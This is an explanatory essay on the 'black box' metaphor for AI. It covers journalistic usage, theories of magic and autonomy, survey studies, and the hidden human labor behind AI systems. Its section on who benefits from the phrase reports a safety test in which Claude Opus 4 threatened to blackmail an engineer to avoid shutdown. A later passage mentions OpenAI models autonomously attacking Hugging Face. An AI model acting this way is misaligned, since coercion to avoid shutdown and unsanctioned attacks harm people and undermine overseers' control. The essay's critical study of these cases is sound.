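Longo and Kudina argue that the metaphor is now both a diagnosis, that people don't know how an algorithm works, and a political criticism, that its opacity prevents public scrutiny. Either can apply without the other. Few people would call an opaque neural network that sorts pictures of galaxies a political problem, while the COMPAS score is a political problem even if its formula is short.

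### What journalists call a black box

Attar and colleagues examined how German-language journalists use the phrase. They found 5,264 articles from 2020 through 2022 in a news database and picked eight at random from each month. The resulting 288 articles came from 126 publications, mainly in Germany, Austria and Switzerland.

The researchers labeled what each black box was, what ideas the surrounding text connected with it, and whether the tone was positive, negative or neutral. They developed their categories from the articles instead of fixing them in advance. In the end they distinguished four uses:

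- a technical term, as for a flight recorder or, sometimes, the data processing in an AI system
- something people can't understand, such as puberty
- something that someone obscures on purpose, such as the complexity behind an automated IT system
- something that someone obscures with malicious intent, as when Iran's rulers cut off the country's internet for six days

Finance and the economy was the most common topic, with 90 labels. Transport had 58, politics 45 and AI 43. The phrase was most often associated with a lack of knowledge, which the researchers labeled 159 times across all topics. They labeled surveillance only 12 times and incomprehensibility 11.

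The main idea in the AI cases was traceability, usually expressed as a demand that people be able to follow how a system reaches its decisions. Lack of knowledge came second. The tone was negative in 33 of the 43 AI cases, neutral in 16 and positive in 5 (some cases had two labels). The tone was much more positive for flight recorders because journalists welcomed their recovery.

These numbers are rougher than they look. The researchers agreed on labels through discussion and did not test whether different people would label the same passage the same way. This matters most for distinguishing between hiding something on purpose and hiding it maliciously, which depends on how a reader judges someone's motives. The researchers also acknowledge that their database contained many business publications, which could explain why finance came first. The link between the phrase and a lack of knowledge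 is unsurprising, since the phrase already refers to something unknown.

Attar and colleagues wanted to show that the phrase "black box" has shifted from technical to metaphorical use. Their three years of articles can show that both uses exist, but demonstrating a shift would require older articles. ChatGPT was released on November 30, 2022, so the sample includes only about a month of the coverage that followed.

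Journalists have used "black box" to describe a household's food waste, Myanmar's army, and soccer players' changing rooms during the pandemic. In most of these cases, somebody inside knew what was going on. A reader who has seen the phrase in such articles could easily assume that somebody at an AI company also knows what is going on inside its systems.

### Where the box ends

The box metaphor suggests that an AI system has a clear boundary, but Ashby didn't think systems have built-in boundaries. Any object has endlessly many properties, so an experimenter has to list the ones that matter.

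He illustrates this with a pendulum 40 centimeters long, measured every quarter of a second. Released at 30 degrees, it swings to 10 degrees and then to 24 degrees on the other side. Released at 10 degrees, it only gets to 3 degrees. If the "system" is just the angle, its behavior is inconsistent, because 10 degrees leads to two different results. Including the pendulum's speed removes the inconsistency, because the pendulum was moving at 10 degrees the first time and at rest the second time.

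Whether a chatbot has a memory depends on what the observer can see. A user who sees only her latest message and the reply may be unable to explain the reply without referring to what she wrote earlier, so the chatbot seems to remember. An engineer who sees everything the software sends to the model can explain the reply from the present input alone, because the software resends the earlier messages each time. Ashby describes two observers having this argument about a box and concludes that they are talking about different systems. He also remarks that hiding some variables can make a system seem miraculous, which is how conjuring works.

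Where people draw the edge of the black box also matters for accountability. In *Seeing without knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue that people should look across a system, at the institutions and people connected with it, instead of only looking inside. The sociologist Angèle Christin's research on how courts use risk scores supports this. She found that legal professionals often ignored the scores or worked around them, which nobody could have learned from the software, however transparent it was.

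### One box or many parts

The metaphor also treats an AI system as a single object. *All Boxes Are Black*, a blog essay, discusses the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's question of whether it should be illegal for a patient to choose a black-box AI surgeon that cures 90 percent of patients over a human who cures 80 percent. The data specialist Vicki Boykis replied by describing an AI surgeon that runs outdated software on a server nobody has upgraded. Her surgeon is a system with parts that someone is responsible for maintaining, whereas Hinton describes his only by its cure rate.

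Some of those parts are easy to understand. *The Black Box Myth* (Salvaggio, 2025) points out that much of what set Elon Musk's chatbot Grok apart came from a line in its system prompt that called for "truthful and based insights". Anyone can read and debate a line like that, but people who call the whole product a black box may not think to ask to see it.

Treating a language model's weights as a single object is less of a mistake, however, because researchers often can't trace an answer to particular neurons. They have good reason to treat the weights as one box until they have a better way to divide them.

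### Sealed to whom

A developer's staff can often open a neural network's file, and sometimes anyone can, but none of them can see from it how the network works. Bowen's case was different, because nearly everyone was kept out of it but the people who had packed it knew what was inside. The term "black box" hides this difference by suggesting that everyone is shut out equally.

The Swiss newspaper Blick confused two kinds of opacity in an article that Attar and colleagues discuss. It called Switzerland's highest court a black box for ordinary people and compared it to social media algorithms whose logic even programmers no longer fully grasp. But judges write down their reasons, which lawyers can read and the public could follow with enough time and training.

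The media scholar Taina Bucher rejects both halves of the metaphor in "Neither Black nor Box", a chapter of her 2018 book *If... Then*. In her view, algorithms aren't wholly opaque, because people learn about them by using them, and she studied how Facebook users do so. Longo and Kudina give the example of drivers for ride-sharing apps, who develop tactics for getting higher fares without seeing the company's algorithm.

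The drivers are using the black box method in Ashby's sense. They vary what they do, see what the app pays them, and look for a pattern. This lets them learn about the app without the company publishing its code. But the method also has the limit Ashby described. A driver might learn when fares go up and never find out whether the app pays her less than another driver for the same trip, because her own record doesn't contain the other driver's fares.

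### What people expect to find inside

People who call for opening the black box usually expect to find an answer inside. Glanville thought they misunderstood the black box, which he saw as an idea an observer uses to bring order to a situation. It therefore can't be opened, and an explanation should be judged by whether it works, not whether it is true. Latour thought people could open black boxes but would find more of them inside, since each part is "a black box full of parts."

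Opening an aircraft's black box can leave people disagreeing about what happened, even when they can all hear the recording. Cabinet (2002), an American culture magazine, described such a dispute over a cockpit recording from a crashed airliner. US investigators translated a pilot's words as "I rely on God", which some people took as a prelude to suicide. Others replied that he was praying because something had gone wrong with the plane, such as a fault that the recorder hadn't captured.

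Longo and Kudina make the most ambitious objection, arguing that critics who use the metaphor rely on two hidden premises: that whatever matters politically about an algorithm is inside it, and that the algorithm is a separate thing that acts on people from outside. Together, these premises imply that users are shut out of politics until someone gives them access. Longo and Kudina call this a category mistake, a term from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Ryle imagined a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges and libraries and then asks where the university is. Similarly, they argue, someone who inspects an algorithm's code to find its political meaning is looking for the wrong sort of thing.

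This seems half right. Publishing code doesn't settle whether a court should use risk scores at all, and it doesn't help people who can't read code. Ananny and Crawford add that even a complete view soon goes out of date, because companies keep changing their systems. But technical facts can be evidence for political claims. When Glenn Rodríguez found a mistake in his COMPAS form, he needed the secret weights to show how much it mattered. The formula would have helped him in a way that a floor plan would not help the visitor to Oxford.

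What people find when they look inside a neural network also depends on what they want to know. A researcher who wants to know what one neuron responds to may now get a useful description, as the 2026 dispute about readable neurons showed. An applicant who wants to know why a model rejected her needs a different kind of explanation.

### Who benefits from the phrase

Salvaggio mainly argues that the AI industry profits from the confusion. AI is easier to sell if people think it is mysterious, or even sublime, he says, and the public then worries less about present harms and more about hypothetical ones. His chief example is a 2025 safety test in which Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional company. The model read emails saying that an engineer planned to shut it down and implying that he was having an affair. In 84 percent of runs, it threatened to blackmail him. The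 news site Axios reported the result and reminded readers that the inner workings of such models are a black box.

Salvaggio objects that readers would imagine hidden moral reasoning in the box. Anthropic's researchers had set up the story so that the model could either blackmail the engineer or accept being shut down, and the model produced text that fit the story. He writes that the part nobody understands is the mathematics that links the words.

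He also separates interpretability from transparency, much as Burrell separates complexity from secrecy. This is his strongest point, because a company can let people believe that nobody understands something it is simply keeping secret. For example, a complaint about undisclosed training data can easily turn into a discussion of how hard neurons are to interpret.

The rest of the charge is weaker. Companies can benefit from a phrase without spreading it for that reason, and Salvaggio himself notes that, without the awe, a technology its makers can't control is just a shoddy one. His account of what is already known is also too simple. He writes that whatever appears most often in the training data appears most often in the output, but that can't explain how a model solves a problem absent from its training data. A model that threatens people in a test could also do so in a real office, whatever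 goes on inside it.

*All Boxes Are Black* accuses people who use the phrase of a different evasion. It argues that they put enormous effort into opening the box but overlook people's responsibility for what they feed into machines and where they use them.

The best defense of the phrase "black box" is that it is accurate. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in 2025 that people outside the field are right to be alarmed that developers don't understand how their own systems work. Salvaggio quotes this statement and agrees with it. This lack of understanding is bad for a company that sells AI to hospitals and banks, and a vaguer phrase such as "advanced technology" would hide it better than "black box" does.

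Lawmakers have also acted on the problem under this name. In a September 2022 article that Attar and colleagues quote, the news site Euractiv linked proposed EU liability rules to the "black box effect" of AI systems that even their developers may not understand. Normally, someone who sues over a defective product has to prove the defect. Under the directive the EU adopted in 2024, a court can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. It covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026.

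Researchers have also organized their work around the metaphor. Longo and Kudina describe how the field of explainable AI set out to replace black boxes with "white" or "glass" ones. No one can say how much of this work the phrase inspired, since the problem would exist under any name. But the phrase gave engineers, lawyers and journalists a common way to refer to the problem.

The alternatives to "black box" also have faults. *The Mirror and the Black Box* (Mishra and Henriksen, 2026) arranges metaphors for AI on seven levels, from tools such as a calculator to godlike beings such as an oracle. The black box is on the second-lowest level, along with libraries and maps. Mishra and Henriksen suggest that it draws attention to a system's complexity and away from its ability to produce something new. But unlike "assistant" or "oracle", it doesn't describe AI as someone with a mind.

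## Seeing AI as autonomous or magical

Critics of the phrase "black box" think it leaves people free to imagine that AI has a mind, even though the phrase doesn't describe AI that way. They argue that when nobody can say how a system gets its results, people start to treat the results as magic, or the system as something that acts by its own will. There are good descriptions of this way of talking, but the evidence about its effects is more limited and mostly concerns AI in general rather than the phrase "black box".

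### Magic as criticism, admission and advertising

People sometimes compare AI to magic as a criticism. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared AI research to alchemy, whose early successes had kept people working on a mistaken idea. Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, revived the comparison decades later. New America's *Don't Believe Every AI You See* (2018) recounts his complaint that machine learning often seemed to work though no one had a sound theory of why, which was a serious matter in healthcare and criminal justice.

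Others call AI "magic" to admit that they don't fully understand it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said in 2018 that deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) was "still a kind of magic", because nobody could fully explain why it worked so well on images and speech. *Toward a phenomenology of mystification* (2026), an ethnographic study of AI technologists, notes that experimenting on generative models is often the only way to study their inner workings.

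Companies market AI products as magic. Runway has advertised "AI Magic Tools", and an AI add-on for the design program Figma was called Magician. The anthropologist M. C. Elish and the technology researcher danah boyd argued in *Situating Methods in the Magic of Big Data and AI* (2018) that this language lets businesses promise far more than their methods can deliver.

In *Is Artificial Intelligence Magic?*, Thomas and Veldhuis take the comparison more literally. They write that magic, in anthropology, usually involves manipulating symbols to change the world, and getting a result without cost or effort. AI fits the first part, since a program turns crime statistics into advice on where to send police, but signing a check fits it too. The second part is more revealing because advertisements for AI promise it, and the promise is false. Thomas and Veldhuis report Elish and boyd's worry that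 talk of magic hides the labor and resources AI requires.

### Enchanted determinism

*Enchanted Determinism* (Campolo and Crawford, 2020) gives the fullest version of the argument. It starts from the sociologist Max Weber's view that modern societies had become "disenchanted", meaning that people no longer believed in mysterious forces and assumed that calculation could, in principle, master everything. Neural networks don't fit this picture neatly because they consist entirely of calculation, yet experts can't fully explain their results. People therefore describe them as both precise and mysterious.

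Campolo and Crawford call this combination enchanted determinism. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Developers show that a system makes accurate predictions, by a measure they chose.
2. Developers, experts or journalists say that nobody can explain how it does this, and often call it magical or superhuman.
3. The accuracy makes an explanation seem unnecessary, so institutions use the system to judge people, for example when they apply for credit or bail.
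4. If the system harms someone, its makers can ask how they could have known, and the person harmed has no stated reasons to dispute.

The "determinism" arises at the third step, when institutions impose a system's classifications on people who have no say in them. Enchanted determinism differs from ordinary hype, which covers up a product's failures, because it depends on the product succeeding, at least by its makers' standard.

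One of Campolo and Crawford's examples is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After AlphaGo made an unexpected move in the second game, Lee said he was speechless, and a Wired reporter called the move beautiful and wrote of machines having "moments of genius". DeepMind's chief executive later compared the play of a successor program, AlphaZero, to chess from another dimension. Campolo and Crawford reply that AlphaGo was doing mathematical optimization on an enormous scale after training on past games.

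That is right, but it doesn't make the move less original. "Superhuman" is also a fair word for a program that beats the best human players. It is misleading when people apply it to tasks that lack such a clear measure of success.

A 2018 study by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski is much closer to the cases that worry Campolo and Crawford. It used photographs from a US dating site, all of white people. A neural network turned each face into 4,096 scores, and a simple statistical model used the scores to guess whether the person was gay. The guesses were right 81 percent of the time for men and 71 percent for women, compared with 61 and 54 percent for people hired online to do the same task. Wang and Kosinski wrote that faces contain more information about sexual orientation than the human brain can perceive, and suggested that hormones before birth might be responsible.

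Campolo and Crawford object that the accuracy figures took the place of an explanation. Nobody had shown which features of the photos the scores depended on. A dating photo also shows things people choose, such as a haircut, glasses or a camera angle, so a correct guess needn't reveal anything about biology.

The figures are also a poor guide to how the model would perform in use. Suppose 50 out of every 1,000 men are gay, and the model is right about 81 percent of each group. It would label about 40 gay men and 180 straight men as gay, so more than four in five of the men it picked out would be straight. Wang and Kosinski said they published the work as a warning, because companies and governments already seemed to be using such tools. Anyone who took the 81 percent as grounds to act on the model's labels would be making a basic mistake in arithmetic, whether or not they saw the model as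 magical.

The last step of the argument, that this talk helps developers escape liability, is the weakest. Campolo and Crawford show how people talk about AI, but they don't describe a developer who escaped liability because of it. Courts can reject complexity as an excuse, as the EU's Court of Justice did in 2025 when it held that complexity doesn't remove a company's duty to explain an automated decision. Northpointe protected COMPAS without appealing to mystery, by claiming a trade secret over a formula that was probably quite simple.

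The third step isn't inevitable. In 2014 researchers added a calculated pattern to a photograph of a panda. People couldn't see the change, but an image classifier labeled the panda a gibbon with high confidence. Campolo and Crawford cite this as a hazard of systems nobody understands, but it equally gives engineers reason to distrust an accuracy score. Mathematicians don't have to take an AI-written proof on faith, since a program checks every step.

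Campolo and Crawford doubt that interpretability research will be enough to dispel enchantment, because the features that matter most to a network's calculation may mean nothing to the person it classifies. They also ask who an explanation is for and who decided on the categories. Wang and Kosinski, for example, could not have learned from better descriptions of neurons whether anyone should guess strangers' sexuality from photographs.

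### Designing magic in or out

If the sense of magic depends partly on presentation, designers can increase or reduce it. *(Un)making AI Magic* (Lupetti and Murray-Rust, 2024) examines 52 projects by master's students at Delft University of Technology who were learning to design products with AI. It starts with four approaches from earlier research and adds three to cover projects that didn't fit.

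| Approach | Example or description | Effect on the sense of magic | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage magic | A car opens its rear door when someone approaches with shopping bags | Raises it | 18 |
| AI as a supernatural being | A therapy tool supposedly understands a client's struggles and creates hopeful pictures | Raises it | 15 |
| Magic metaphors | A hotel lantern, inspired by Harry Potter, seems to move light from one object to another | Raises it | 4 |
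| Showing the mechanism | A photo booth takes extra pictures from the back and sides and posts them online | Lowers it | 3 |
| Exposing beliefs | A digital newspaper has a dial that changes an article's political slant | Lowers it | 1 |
| Playing with AI | People train small appliances to respond to their own vocal sounds | Does both | 1 |
| Taking AI for granted | The design leaves AI in the background | No clear effect | 4 |

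The remaining projects mostly didn't involve AI. Among those that did, 37 used an approach that adds to the sense of magic and four used one that reduces it. Lupetti and Murray-Rust say this could mean that the students weren't critical enough, or that the course had steered them. Lupetti and Murray-Rust also sorted the projects themselves, based on pictures, videos and the students' written accounts, so the results are better evidence of how young designers present AI than of how users see it.

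The students who treated AI as a supernatural being often did less technical work. Many relied on storytelling or on a person secretly playing the part of the machine. It seems that not knowing how a system works can affect the people who design products with it as well as those who buy them.

Among the disenchanting examples, the photo booth shows people that they can lose control of their pictures. Another project, a health mirror, has a second set of knobs on the back that let a hidden person change what the user is offered. Both make a system less mysterious by showing who controls it. None of the examples explains a neural network's weights, so designers can take this approach today without waiting for researchers to understand every neuron.

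Lupetti and Murray-Rust don't want designers to remove enchantment altogether. People can enjoy a cartoon without believing that the characters think, and they could enjoy an AI product the same way if its makers were honest about it.

Chatbot developers face a similar choice about how their products describe themselves. The February 2026 blog post *Making and unmaking AI metaphors and magic*, from Making Science Public, recalls that chatbots used to give mostly magical metaphors when asked to describe themselves, whereas Claude later offered "I'm just text in a box". The post leaves open whether Anthropic intended this change or different prompts produced it.

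### What Americans compare AI to

Designers and critics may talk about magic more than the public does. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked 12,933 Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like ... because ...". They recruited about 1,000 people in each of 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024, and the sample matched the US population on gender, ethnicity, education and age. They removed invalid answers, including some that ChatGPT seemed to have written, which left 11,790 metaphors. They then used software and their own judgment to find 20 common types.

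The most common metaphors were fairly mundane. Tools and brains each made up 10 percent, search engines 9 percent and assistants 8 percent. Openly magical or divine metaphors made up about 6 percent in total, with genies, wizards and fortune tellers at 4 percent, gods at 1 percent, and fairy godmothers and other figures from folklore at a little under 1 percent. "Black box" was not one of the 20 types of metaphor.

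This is evidence against the idea that most people see AI as magic, but it isn't decisive. The question was which metaphor best describes how AI works, and someone who answers "a search engine" may still be in awe of AI.

Cheng and colleagues also measured how human-like the metaphors were, using a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit better than "it" in place of "AI", as in "AI is a teacher". The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34 percent relative to its starting level. A similar automated score for warmth rose by 41 percent, while one for competence fell by 8 percent. Comparisons with friends, teachers, assistants and gods became more common, and those with computers and search engines less common. Comparisons with genies showed no clear trend. The main change was therefore towards seeing AI as friendly and somewhat like a person, which is different from seeing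 it as mysterious.

Metaphors were modestly related to trust. People's age, gender, ethnicity and use of AI, together with the date, explained 12 percent of the variation in how much they trusted it. Adding the type of metaphor raised this to 15 percent, and adding the scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence raised it to 21 percent. People who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and people who compared it to a thief trusted it less. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from the data whether the metaphor or the trust came first. Someone might call a chatbot a friend because they already trust it. Participants also gave their metaphors before answering the questions about trust, which could have influenced their answers.

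### Who finds AI magical

In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) measured the sense of magic more directly and examined whether people who understand AI are keener to use it. Most people expect them to be. When the researchers surveyed 36 executives at a European insurance company, all 36 said they would target AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

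Seven studies suggested the opposite. The first compared 27 countries and found that those with more AI expertise had less enthusiastic populations, even after adjusting for income, education and life expectancy. This is weak evidence about individuals, because the expertise measure depended on things like how many people had AI-related job titles. The other six tested people's knowledge with multiple-choice questions and measured their willingness to use AI on rating scales. The table shows how much the rating changed, on average, with each additional correct answer.

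| Participants | What they rated | Change per correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 234 undergraduates | Using a chatbot for written assignments | −0.05 |
| 401 online participants | Their use of AI tools in the past six months | −0.09 |
| 1,006 people representative of the US | Preferring AI to a person for five tasks | −0.10 |
| 1,000 online participants | General openness to AI products | −0.04 |
| 1,099 online participants | Preferring AI to a person for 26 tasks | −0.05 |
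| 1,006 online participants, split by type of task | Preferring AI for tasks that seem to need human qualities | −0.12 |
| | Preferring AI for tasks that don't | +0.08 |

In the representative sample, participants who answered ten more of the 25 questions correctly gave ratings about one point lower, on average, on a seven-point scale. The difference is noticeable, but it corresponds to a large gap in knowledge.

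Tully and colleagues attribute the pattern to people seeing AI as magical. In two of the studies, they asked participants whether they agreed with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry". People who knew less about AI agreed more. In the representative sample, however, seeing AI as magical accounted for only 0.01 to 0.03 of the 0.10-point difference per answer. In the study of general openness to AI products, it could account for roughly the whole effect when combined with feelings of awe.

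Careless answers might also explain some of the result. A person who clicks at random will do badly on the test and end up near the middle of the rating scale, which could be well above what careful participants choose. Among the undergraduates, 41.9 percent failed an attention check. The result for that group remained significant when they were excluded, and the later studies screened participants more strictly, so carelessness is unlikely to explain all of it.

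People who knew less about AI found it more magical, but they rated it less capable and were more afraid of its effects on humanity. These two findings don't fit neatly with enchanted determinism, in which, according to Campolo and Crawford, mystery and a reputation for accuracy support each other.

The studies also concern people's lack of expertise, not technical opacity. People who score well on such tests are presumably more likely to know that researchers can't fully explain neural networks, yet they found AI less magical. Perhaps knowing roughly what kind of process is going on is enough to make AI seem less magical. Someone who has learned that a chatbot predicts one token at a time may be unable to explain a particular reply and still not think it is magic.

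Tully and colleagues warn that explaining AI could make it less appealing, and suggest that companies might benefit from marketing to people who know less about it. The abstract on Longoni's university page goes further and says that keeping an aura of magic around AI could help adoption. If companies follow this advice, they will have a commercial reason not to explain AI to their customers.

### An agent or a tool

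*Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) varied the words used to describe AI to test whether they change people's views. The study came after the auction house Christie's sold an AI-generated portrait for $432,000, all of which went to the art collective that had selected, printed and marketed the picture. The researchers asked how people would divide the credit and responsibility for AI art among those involved, including the AI system.

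Some participants saw the system as a human-like technology that can make decisions, and others saw it as only a tool. According to a summary by MIT Sloan, the more human-like people thought it was, the more credit and responsibility they gave it. By itself, this is only a correlation, but Epstein and colleagues also found that describing AI as an agent rather than a tool made it seem more human-like and affected how people assigned credit and blame.

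This is the best evidence that wording can move responsibility away from people, because the researchers controlled the wording. But it comes from art, where it is often unclear who deserves credit even without a computer. A court deciding who should pay for a faulty medical device can rely on contracts, test results and the law, and would probably be less swayed by a choice of noun.

None of these studies varied whether AI was called a "black box". Cheng and colleagues collected people's own metaphors, Tully and colleagues tested people's knowledge, and Epstein and colleagues compared the words "agent" and "tool". Bonezzi and colleagues compared how well people think they understand decisions made by humans and by algorithms. The claim that the phrase "black box" leads people to see AI as magical or autonomous is therefore an inference from related research.

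The phrase could have the opposite effect. German-language journalists mostly used it about AI in a negative tone, which might make their readers warier of the technology and more inclined to hold somebody responsible for it.

Researchers could easily test the effect of the term "black box" directly. They could give all participants the same account of a system that wrongly refused a loan, but describe the system to one group as a black box, to another as a neural network that experts can't fully explain, and to a third as a formula the bank keeps secret. They could then ask how magical the system seemed and who was to blame.

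### Two meanings of autonomy

"Autonomous" is harder to dismiss than "magical" because it is now plainly accurate in one sense. In its 2018 post, New America complained that spectacles such as AlphaGo's victory made people think there was little difference between IBM's Watson, a system designed for a discrete task, and Data, the *Star Trek* android, whom it called an autonomous being able to participate in society. At the time, AI products needed a lot of help to do anything outside their specialty.

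AI agents can now do long tasks without help. METR, the nonprofit that evaluated GPT-5, tracks this with the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about one hour. On METR's tasks, which are mostly about software, the horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months.

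A 27-hour horizon means that a model completes only about half of the tasks that would take a person 27 hours, though it may work much faster than a person would. Even so, someone who calls these systems autonomous because they can finish several days' work unaided is not being misled by a metaphor.

Working over a long time horizon doesn't make an agent "autonomous" in the other sense, which is being independent of human design and choice. People choose what a model trains on and what the training rewards. They also decide an agent's job, which files and tools it can use, and whether anyone checks the result. People have fewer chances to step in when an agent works longer between checks, but the agent works that way because somebody set it up to.

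AI systems can also produce results that nobody intended. New America describes how the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney searched for her own name on Google and saw advertisements falsely suggesting that she had an arrest record. When she tested other names, typically Black names brought up such advertisements and typically white names did not. According to New America, Google's system was learning from what earlier users had clicked on. This could happen without anyone at Google wanting it, but people had built the system to choose advertisements by predicting clicks, and people could change it.

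The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were autonomous in that they carried out the attack on their own, but they were not independent of OpenAI, which had trained them and was responsible for the conditions in which they ran.

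## The human work and decisions that the framing leaves out

A picture of AI as a box with an input and an output leaves out OpenAI and anyone else responsible for what the box does. Latour's idea of blackboxing partly explains this, since he thought a machine's success makes its makers invisible. An essay in The Conversation (2026) criticizes the broader habit of representing AI as an almost alien thing, beyond anyone's control or decisions. It connects this habit to what the political theorist Langdon Winner called "autonomous technology" in 1977, the idea that machines have taken on a life of their own.

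The complaint that the framing leaves people out matters only if those people affect how AI systems behave. Following a single language model from its data to its users is one way to check.

### From Reddit votes to ChatGPT

The best-documented example is the line of OpenAI models that led to the first ChatGPT in November 2022. It began with GPT-3, which learned from web pages, books and encyclopedia articles. People had written these for other people to read, and most had no idea that a company would train a model on them.

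Engineers decided how much weight to give each source of training text. One source was a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and OpenAI kept only pages whose links had earned at least three points from users' votes. Reddit users had therefore helped select the training text without knowing it. According to OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, this collection made up about 4 percent of the available text but 22 percent of the training mixture, almost six times the share it would have had based on size alone.

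GPT-3 could continue text but was poor at following instructions, so OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, most of them in the United States and Southeast Asia, to help train it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the contractors' work. They wrote good answers to some prompts, and for about 33,000 others they ranked between four and nine answers that models had produced. Each ranking compared six to 36 pairs of answers, for a total of roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons. OpenAI trained a second network to predict these preferences and used its predictions to score the language model's answers in further training.

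Contractors who compared the same pair of answers agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time. When people disagree this often, it matters who they are and what they are told to value. OpenAI told them to put helpfulness first when they produced training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when they evaluated the finished model. Somebody at the company chose those priorities, and a user could not have learned this from the chatbot's replies alone.

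Developers have since written much longer rules for how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. A business that builds a product on a model adds its own system prompt. A hospital or school then decides what to use the product for and whether anyone will check the results. A chatbot may give bad medical advice because of a web page in its training data, a rater who preferred confident answers, or a business that used the system prompt to tell it to keep replies short.

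### Who labels the data, and for how much

The anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri named this kind of labor in their 2019 book *Ghost Work*. They studied people in the United States and India who did small online tasks for AI systems and websites, and found that companies often hid the work on purpose. In one example, an Uber driver has shaved off his beard, so the software that checks his identity can't match his selfie to his photo on file. A worker in Hyderabad has a few moments to decide whether the two pictures show the same man, and the driver may assume that a machine made the decision.

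Gray and Suri think automation keeps creating work like this, because whenever software takes over one task, people find new ones that it can't yet do. In image recognition, for example, nearly 50,000 online workers in 167 countries helped sort the pictures in ImageNet. InceptionV1, the network with the cat-and-car neuron, learned its categories from that collection.

The pay was often very low. In 2018 Kotaro Hara and colleagues analyzed 3.8 million tasks that 2,676 people did on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for such work. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, counting unpaid time such as looking for tasks. Only 4 percent earned more than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25.

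Some of the work is also unpleasant. In January 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in Time magazine that OpenAI had hired the outsourcing company Sama, whose workers in Kenya read and labeled descriptions of sexual abuse, violence and hate speech. OpenAI needed the labels to train a filter that would detect such text. It paid Sama $12.50 an hour, and the workers took home between $1.32 and $2. Sama replied that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax, which is still less than a third of what OpenAI paid, and that its fee also covered managers, quality checks and other costs.

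By 2025 developers increasingly wanted people with specialized knowledge. As models improved, an ordinary reader could no longer tell which of two answers about tax law was better. That September, Business Insider reported that xAI had laid off at least 500 general data annotators, about a third of its annotation team, while planning to hire many more specialists. The next month, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models.

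Mercor, a company that supplies such experts, said in October 2025 that it had more than 30,000 of them, that they earned over $85 an hour on average, and that it paid out more than $1.5 million a day. At $85 an hour, $1.5 million pays for about 17,600 hours, or roughly 35 minutes a day for each of 30,000 people. The work therefore seems far from steady, with some experts presumably working full days while many others had no work.

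The Guardian reported in September 2025 that people hired through a contractor to rate answers from Google's Gemini started at $16 an hour, or $21 if they had more expertise. One rater initially had 30 minutes for each task, but this was later cut to 15. A rater with half the time can check fewer facts, so a manager's decision about deadlines can affect which answers a model is trained to give.

### A robot that cooks noodles

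Labeling usually happens long before anyone uses a product, but in a robotics lab the hidden people can be standing just out of view. *Accomplishing Robotic Autonomy* (Xu and Hauser, 2024) describes a year of observation at a university lab, with 45 visits of two to five hours. Xu watched engineers develop a humanoid robot that the study calls Dra.

The team made a video of Dra cooking instant noodles. The robot is alone in the frame as it puts a pot on a burner, adds the noodles and seasoning, and stirs. It then hands the pot to a person, and the caption "Good humanoid!" appears.

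An operator in a virtual-reality headset was controlling the robot's movements. The team kept the operator, the cables and the safety tether out of the shot. They had also opened the noodle packet beforehand and put the seasoning in a plastic bottle, because Dra's grippers struggled with the foil sachet. They poured the water themselves, since a spill could have damaged the robot.

The video's title described it as a "VR teleoperation demo", and on-screen labels showed that the team had sped it up by two to four times. A careful viewer therefore knew that a person was in control, but not that the team had changed the task to suit the robot, so even accurate labels could leave a generous impression of what the robot could do.

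In the 2026 essay *How Human Labor Disappears in the Making of Autonomous Machines*, Miller describes less candid displays. At a conference, a robot hugged a speaker while an operator controlled it out of sight. At a robot race, two engineers supported the frame that would catch the robot if it fell and two more steered it, but the camera showed only the robot. Miller adds that the engineers dismissed their own work as tinkering. When a four-legged robot broke down, two of them laughed and told her there were 30 possible causes.

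Miller concludes that machine autonomy is a performance and not a real feature. This is true of a robot with a hidden operator, but it doesn't follow that it is true of systems that run without one, such as the coding agents METR has timed. Even Dra was partly autonomous. In another test, it ran the team's own code to pick up a hammer-like object and put it in a box, while an engineer kept his feet on the robot's heel to keep it balanced.

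### Shops without cashiers

Amazon's Just Walk Out shops let customers leave without paying at a till. Cameras and sensors track what each person picks up, and software works out the bill. In April 2024 Amazon said it was removing the system from its US grocery stores. The Information had reported that the shops depended heavily on workers in India. Its reporter, quoted by Retail Insight Network, said there were about 700 human reviews per 1,000 sales in May 2022. Amazon's target was 20 to 50. Other outlets recast the reviewers as remote cashiers. Entrepreneur, for instance, described off-site cashiers watching on video what shoppers picked up.

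Amazon denied that its staff watched live video to produce receipts, and said they labeled shopping data to improve the software. Dilip Kumar, one of the system's inventors, described the work to Fortune in *Amazon's co-inventor of 'Just Walk Out' tech* (Del Rey, 2024). Reviewers marked who had taken which item in recorded videos to create training data. They also checked samples of the software's work, because a system "can't audit itself", and reviewed visits where the software's confidence was low. Kumar said that people reviewed only a small portion of receipts, but wouldn't give the number.

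When asked about the 700 reviews, Kumar said the figure sounded high and probably combined different kinds of work. Amazon had labeled a large share of visits while developing its bigger stores, but not while generating customers' receipts.

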